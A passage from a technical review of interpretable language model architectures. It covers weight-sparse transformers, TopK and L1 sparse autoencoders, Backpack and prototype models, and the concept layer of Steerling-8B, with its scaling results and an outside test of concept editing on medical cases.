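Making sparse models larger doesn't solve the problem of how much computation they need, however. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current hardware is built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020,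 and to use such models to learn what to look for in dense ones.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with translators between its internal states and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became far more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt with a different signal had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

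In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a trained model and approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. When they did this to all 48 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the remaining values, the resulting model had a loss of 3.44. A sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text. Because the products only approximate the original matrices, findings about the sparse version may not be true of the original model in every detail.

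### Are the circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work using simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a sentence with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's. About 30 parts were enough to get more than 95% of the answers right, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled this circuit from parts that served other purposes.

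A second test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia called him". In the examples used for the search, the two names always differed in gender, so matching the gender of the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite of the second. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. In those cases, the complete model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero, which means they had reached the right answers in the search examples for the wrong reason. A reader who trusted the diagram would have misjudged the model.

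Normalisation causes part of the trouble. It rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so when few parts are left on, it magnifies their small contributions. When Drori froze the scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Drori attributes the problem to the method used to find circuits, not to the sparse training. That seems right, since the search doesn't affect how few connections the model has. But the figure of one sixteenth does depend on the search. Drori also set the switched-off parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the original results.

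Yan and colleagues looked for circuits in a sparse model trained from scratch, but in two of their four tasks, switching off the circuit they found hardly reduced the model's performance, or even improved it. They trained the model without Gao and colleagues' limit on activations, so the method was not quite the same.

One can also examine single weights without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of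 all places did not count. These are the shares of nonzero weights whose rule passed reliably on new text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The comparison between the second and third models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and differ in the sparsity constraint. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a short description, but roughly nine out of ten nonzero weights in the sparse model of that pair still had none. Some of these weights have so little effect that there may be nothing to describe. Among the weights that mattered most in the sparse models, about a quarter had a short description.

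### A penalty or a fixed count

Researchers use both penalties and built-in constraints to enforce sparsity in sparse autoencoders, so the two approaches can be compared directly. One of the image models had sparse autoencoders between its layers to rewrite internal vectors using a few items from a dictionary. More often, researchers attach them to a finished language model to analyse its hidden states.

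Suppose that the items are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so that each strength can be chosen separately. Let a be the strength that would reproduce the hidden state exactly, and z the strength that the autoencoder assigns. With an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute value, training minimises

(a − z)² + λ|z|

for each item. For positive a, the minimum lies at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. The penalty removes weak items, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every item it keeps. A fixed count, known as TopK, keeps the k largest strengths as they are and sets the others to zero. The table compares the two for three items, with λ = 2 and k = 2. The error is the sum of the squared differences.

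| Exact strengths | L1 penalty | Error | TopK | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.8 | 4, 2, 0 | 2.64 | 5, 3, 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.01 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.01 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 |

In the first row, both methods choose the same two items, and their results differ only because of shrinkage. In the last row, the fixed count does worse because three items matter and it can keep only two. The penalty adapts the number of items to the input, but nobody can know that number in advance. The fixed count sets a maximum before training starts.

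The autoencoder can also lower the penalty without making the description sparser. If training doesn't fix the length of the items, the autoencoder can halve every strength and double the length of every item, which halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rescaling doesn't get around a fixed count.

Leo Gao and others used the fixed count in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* in 2024, and it has since become common. A later variant, BatchTopK, sets the count for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more items than others.

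Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied the fixed count to the language model itself rather than to the analysis of it. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each feed-forward step has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight may be active for any token. The step's contribution to the hidden state is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, one per active neuron, whatever the text or the weights.

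To test whether the neurons mean anything, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of them from the passages that activated them most, then use each description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive ones. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for neurons from a model that had as many neurons but no limit on how many are active. Guessing would give 50%. This control, which the monotonic layer lacked, shows that the limit made the difference, not the number of neurons. But the limit requires a larger model, since an unrestricted one with 1,024 neurons per layer predicted the stories about as well. They did not train a version with an L1 penalty, so their experiment compares a built-in limit only with no limit.

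They then used the model to test sparse autoencoders, because its correct items are known. They gave an autoencoder the output of one feed-forward step, along with the correct total number of items and the correct number active at once. On average, the closest item it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the true vector, where 1 means the same direction. A related method, which predicts the step's output from its input, reached 0.71. Even with the right form, the autoencoder mostly missed the units the network was using. The search for better units may also be less necessary than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models describe the models' calculations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder items do.

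### Fixed senses for every word

Two other designs constrain the last step of the prediction and leave the transformer before it as it is. In Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, every word has 16 sense vectors, which do not depend on the text around it. To predict the next word, the model forms the sum

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ · C(xⱼ)ₗ,

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense of the j-th word so far and the weights αₗⱼ are never negative. A fixed linear map turns o into a score for each possible next word.

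Each sense therefore raises the scores of some next words and lowers those of others in fixed proportions, and the context can only change how strongly. One sense of "science" favours continuations such as "fiction", and another favours words connected with "settled". One sense of "CEO" favours "he" over "she", and scaling it down reduced this bias in a limited test. In an ordinary transformer, a similar change could have the opposite effect in another sentence.

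Because the weights cannot be negative, the word "not" can't turn the contribution of another word's sense into its opposite. It can only reduce that sense's weight or add senses of its own. After two words, the sum includes at most 32 vectors. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so the constraint doesn't make it any easier to tell why a sense received a high weight in a particular sentence.

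The largest Backpack contains a transformer with 124 million parameters, and its senses bring the total to 170 million, about a third more. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. It scored lower than that transformer on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%) but higher on predicting the last word of a passage (37.5% against 34.9%).

### Prototypes and what they leave over

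PRISM, which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe, brings the prototypes of ProtoPNet to text. It compares the final hidden state z with a bank of learned prototype vectors pᵢ and keeps the most similar few, with their similarities aᵢ as strengths. Whatever they fail to reproduce is the residual, r = z − Σ aᵢpᵢ. If W is the map from hidden states to word scores, then

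Wz = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr.

Every score is exactly the sum of contributions from a few prototypes and one from the residual. The prototypes' strengths are never negative, so each prototype always favours the same words.

With the residual included, however, the equation holds for any prototypes. For example, if z = (3, 4) and the only prototype is an arbitrary p = (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the prototype accounts for (0.6, 0) and the residual is (2.4, 4). If a word's score is the sum of z's two coordinates, the score is 7. The prototype contributes 0.6 and the residual 6.4, so the breakdown is exact but explains almost none of the score.

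The content comes from three penalties. The first grows with the squared length of the residual, the second pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of training text, and the third pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. ProtoPNet replaced its prototypes with real training patches, but Ley and colleagues leave out that step because the same context can have many reasonable next words. In their larger models, prototypes had an average similarity of about 0.94 to 1 with the nearest hidden state from real text. A reader can therefore look up the passages that a prototype resembles, but those passages may have nothing in common.

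PRISM has been trained at larger sizes than the other designs here, except Steerling-8B. Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, and their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a larger model that passes its predictions through a concept layer.

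## In a language model with a concept layer, what is guaranteed and what is only optimised?

Steerling-8B combines a built-in constraint with several penalties in a single layer. Most of the evidence about it comes from Madsen and colleagues, who wrote the technical report and are on the team at Guide Labs, the company that made the model.

The model has about 8 billion parameters and writes by diffusion. During training, a marker replaces some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the originals. To write, it begins with a block of 64 markers and replaces them with tokens one by one, starting where it is most confident. An ordinary transformer does most of the computation. The concept layer sits between the transformer's last hidden state and the map that produces token scores.

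### One hidden state in three parts

For each token, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks read it. One estimates how strongly each of 33,732 named concepts is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meaning training is free to choose. Every concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each vector by its concept's strength and adding up the results gives a sum k̂ for the named concepts and a sum û for the unnamed ones. The layer then computes

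ε = h − k̂ − û, and passes on h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Here ε is the residual. The score of a possible word y is h̄ multiplied by a fixed list of weights W_y, so it splits into

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at any token, a fixed limit like the one in TopK autoencoders. The score is therefore the exact sum of at most 160 concept contributions and one from the residual, for any text and any weights.

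An automated process produced the concept names. A language model tagged short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, and the language model gave each group a name, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Guide Labs then trained another model to label the whole training text with these concepts.

### A sum that holds for any concepts

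Putting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

The layer passes on exactly the hidden state it received, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) draws the model's computation the same way, with one step that removes the concept information and another that adds it back. This equality between input and output would hold for random concept vectors too, just as PRISM's breakdown holds for any prototypes, so on its own it doesn't restrict what the concept vectors can be.

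Suppose that h is (6, 4) and that the score of the word "doctor" is the sum of the two numbers, which is 10. Here are three ways to split it:

| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Contributions to the score | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly named | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 6 + 3 + 1 | 90% |
| Mostly unnamed | (0, 0) | (5, 4) | (1, 0) | 0 + 9 + 1 | 90% |
| Mostly residual | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (5.7, 3.8) | 0.3 + 0.2 + 9.5 | 5% |

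The model gives "doctor" the same score in every row. Madsen and colleagues warn about the last case, where the residual contributes most of the score and the split is exact but "practically vacuous".

Without the residual, the layer would actually restrict the model. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that passed on only k̂ + û. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the residual. The model chose the right ending for a short text about 31% of the time without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%.

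The unnamed concepts could hardly have replaced the residual. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 of their vectors from the same 256 vectors, so their sums can reach only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space. Even without a residual, the model would not have to use the named concepts, because its predictions could still rely on the unnamed ones. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues classify designs with such side channels as giving up some structural fidelity for capability.

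### What training has to add

Because h̄ equals h, the word-prediction loss would be the same whatever the concepts were, so training on it alone would not push the model towards useful concepts. Guide Labs changes this in several ways.

Residual dropout sets randomly chosen parts of the residual ε to zero during training. If the whole residual were missing in the example, the score would fall from 10 to 9 in the first two rows and to 0.5 in the last. A model that relies on the residual therefore predicts badly under dropout. The dropout rate was 10% for most of training and 30% in the later stages.

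The concept loss compares the named concepts with the labels. A label states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The program therefore computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once,

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are its strengths at the hidden tokens. Strengths of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere give 0.75. The loss is small if this probability is close to 1 for passages with the label and close to 0 for the others.

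A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to match h minus the vectors of the labelled concepts. If they match this difference perfectly and the named concepts agree with the labels, the residual is zero. An independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û to discourage the unnamed concepts from duplicating information in the named ones. Like the concurvity penalty for additive models, it penalises only linear dependence.

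Both of these losses adjust only the network for the unnamed concepts, so they don't push the transformer towards hidden states that concepts can describe more easily. Any such pressure has to come from the concept loss and from predicting words under dropout. Guide Labs gives all three penalties a weight of 1, but a fixed weight doesn't determine how well the trained model meets each goal.

The last measure is teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones before the model computes its word scores. This is meant to limit leakage, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, which uses the labels throughout. But there are no labels when the model is in use, so Steerling-8B has to learn to work with its own predictions.

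Guide Labs therefore lowered the probability of substitution from 100% to 50% during the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, and then to zero during mid-training, which used a further 150 billion tokens. In a trial with a smaller model, lowering it to zero during the main run reduced the rating for how well the concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. The last stage, instruction tuning, used no substitution, so leaks could develop then.

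### Five conditions, two of them built in

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. For the concept layer, these conditions depend on different parts of the design:

| Condition | What it requires | What secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The architecture |
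| Agreement | The contributions correctly predict what an edit will do | The architecture, for edits inside the layer |
| Validity | The model has met this kind of edit in training | Training |
| Interpretation | Each name correctly describes what its concept encodes | Labels and training |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction | Training |

Agreement is the strongest of these guarantees. In the "mostly named" row, halving the strengths of all the named concepts lowers their contribution from 6 to 3 and the score from 10 to 7, as the breakdown predicts. This works only if the program keeps the residual from before the edit. If it recomputed the residual, the new value would make up the difference and the score would stay at 10.

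The concepts are native to the model in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They are on the path to the output, but they cancel out of every prediction unless someone edits the layer. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that the model could look interpretable without its concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Edits inside the layer do change the scores, so the objection is too strong there, but the architecture alone does not rule out the problem for unedited predictions.

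The exact prediction also applies only within the concept layer. To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to hidden states in earlier transformer layers as well, and the later layers can respond in any way. After the main training run, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of validity, since training had never included such edits.

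In mid-training, they therefore added vectors in the same way and used two more penalties. One was high if the added concept did not become active, and the other if the model did not favour words typical of it. A language model then rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for how well they read:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
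| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the text reads worse. Mid-training improved the ratings for both concept strength and text quality, though part of the improvement may come from better training data.

### How the cost changes with scale

Guide Labs also studied how the layer affects models of increasing size. It trained ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept layer. For each of these four families, it set four computing budgets, trained several model sizes on each, and fitted a curve to the best loss. An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or about 0.87. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

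| Family | Exponent of the loss | Estimated loss with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed with scale. The fits show no sign of a growing gap, but taken literally they don't show a fixed one either, because a fixed gap would leave the exponents unchanged. According to the fits, models with concepts improve faster with scale than ordinary ones and would eventually overtake them.

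Madsen and colleagues give a reasonable explanation. The number of concepts is the same at every model size, so the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest concept models perform unusually badly, so the curve looks steeper. But if the curve is distorted, we can't use it to determine how much the layer will hurt performance in bigger models.

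Madsen and colleagues say their study covers three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets for the concept models run only from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31. The study reaches three orders of magnitude only by including Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², and it has no model of that size without the layer for comparison. The curve for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction over such a distance, but it only shows how predictable the model's loss is and doesn't measure how the layer affects it.

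### Do the concepts improve with scale?

The researchers also fitted curves to four measures of interpretability. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. The third is the concept share, the proportion of a word's score that comes from the concepts, calculated using absolute values. The fourth is name alignment, for which a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept's vector favours most fit the concept's name.

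All four measures improved with computation in both families. The fits accounted for between 49% and 75% of the variation among individual models, and for 62% to 94% when they used the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. Both kinds of fit give predictions for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
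| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept share | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Name alignment, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The predictions for the concept share and name alignment are close. For the independence loss, Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the model did better than the first prediction. However, its loss was two and a half times the second prediction, which came from the fit that matched the small models better.

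The exact match on concept loss means little because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' test of its labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of 0.0022. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more useful figure, an area under the ROC curve of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text. Guessing would give 50%.

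Properties that depend on penalties can also get worse again during training. The independence loss stayed low for most of the main run, then rose sharply in the last third, as the training texts contained more hidden tokens and the model relied more on its own concept predictions. Mid-training reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but it was 2.86 after instruction tuning. In that same stage, the concept share rose to 0.893 and name alignment to 3.81. The exact sum held throughout because it is built into the model.

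### Comparison with other models

These are average scores on standard tests, in per cent. The base models took seven tests and the instruction-tuned ones six.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

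Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other base models, which average 57.8. Guide Labs points out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap grows to 26% after instruction tuning. None of the other models is recent, and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, since the models also differ in their training text and methods. Madsen and colleagues report two mistakes that had little to do with the layer. They hid too many tokens late in the main run and included too little mathematics and code. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had dropped to 29.8% by the end of that run, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 46.4% after mid-training.

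### How much do the named concepts contribute?

The concept share of 0.876 includes both named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones. The share could be 90% even if the named concepts contributed nothing, as the "mostly unnamed" row shows. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and the reconstruction loss trains them to supply whatever the labels don't cover.

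Using absolute values can inflate the concepts' share as well. Contributions of 50 from named concepts, −49 from unnamed ones and 9 from the residual also add up to 10. The concepts' share is then 99/108, or 92%, although together they add only 1 point to the score and the residual adds 9.

Some of the unnamed concepts have a recognisable meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken characters. But someone had to work out these meanings after training, as is done with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

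Guide Labs also reports in its release post that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. This is better evidence than the share, because it tests the model without the residual. It seems to conflict with the earlier trial, in which leaving out the residual did clear harm, but that model was trained without one from the start. Removing the unnamed concepts in the same way would show how well the model can perform with the named ones.

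### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues discuss leakage as a failure of the interpretation condition. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to a score would still be exact, but its name would describe only part of what it carries. None of their four measures would detect this. The independence loss compares the named concepts as a group with the unnamed ones, and name alignment depends on the words a concept favours, not on when it becomes active.

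Ismail and colleagues come closest to testing for leakage. They trained simple classifiers to detect labelled concepts from either the concept layer's representations or the residual ones, and the concept representations gave better results at every model size. Information about the concepts is therefore easier to find in the concept layer, where it should be. A leakage test like the one for the bone-spur unit would instead check whether a person's gender can be predicted from the exact strength of "sports" in passages that all have that label. Gao and colleagues describe another language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to remove concept information from its side channel. This also protects only the side channel, and a named concept could still carry information that its name doesn't describe.

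The ratings for name alignment come from the same language model that tagged the documents and named the concepts, so the ratings may share quirks with the tags and names. Guide Labs also had eight people look at lists of words typical of 34 concepts and score possible names without knowing their source. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones. The automatic names therefore describe the groups of passages well, at least in this small sample. The raters did not examine what the trained model's concepts respond to.

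Even with perfect names, the breakdown would cover only the last step. A reader might see that a concept for emergency medicine gave the word "ambulance" a high score, but not why the transformer found that concept in the text, because the 32 layers below are unconstrained. Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about the output, and write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

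### A test by outsiders

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients to Steerling-8B. Of these, 144 involved a danger that called for action, such as a severe allergic reaction, and the model recognised 51. For each case, they then selected the 20 named concepts most closely associated with that kind of danger and set their strengths to fixed values between 0 and 1.

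They report the results for the 132 dangerous cases that a physician had written, of which the model had originally recognised 47 and missed 85:

| Edit | Missed dangers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Danger concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Of the fixed values Basu and colleagues tried for the danger concepts, zero worked best, which would be surprising if those concepts helped the model recognise danger. The difference from random concepts was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). They conclude that the edits only disturbed the model and that its concepts contribute almost nothing.

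The first conclusion is well supported for this task, but chance alone may explain much of the disturbance. The model apparently sampled its words at random, so even a tiny change could lead to a different answer. If it had answered every case afresh with the same 36% chance of recognising a danger, it would have corrected about 36% of its misses and lost about 64% of its correct answers, which is close to the result for random concepts. Repeating the unedited run would have shown how many answers change without an edit.

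The second conclusion rests mainly on the finding that 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01. The remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, and the layer lets at most 32 named concepts contribute at a time. The small number of active concepts is therefore expected from the design, and it does not show how much those concepts contribute. Basu and colleagues also describe all the named concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are.

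Even so, the test is directly relevant to the promise that users can correct the model through its concepts. The architecture guarantees that an edit changes the word scores by a known amount. Whether the edited model recognises an allergic reaction depends on what its concepts came to represent in training. In this test, the edits lost more correct answers than they gained.
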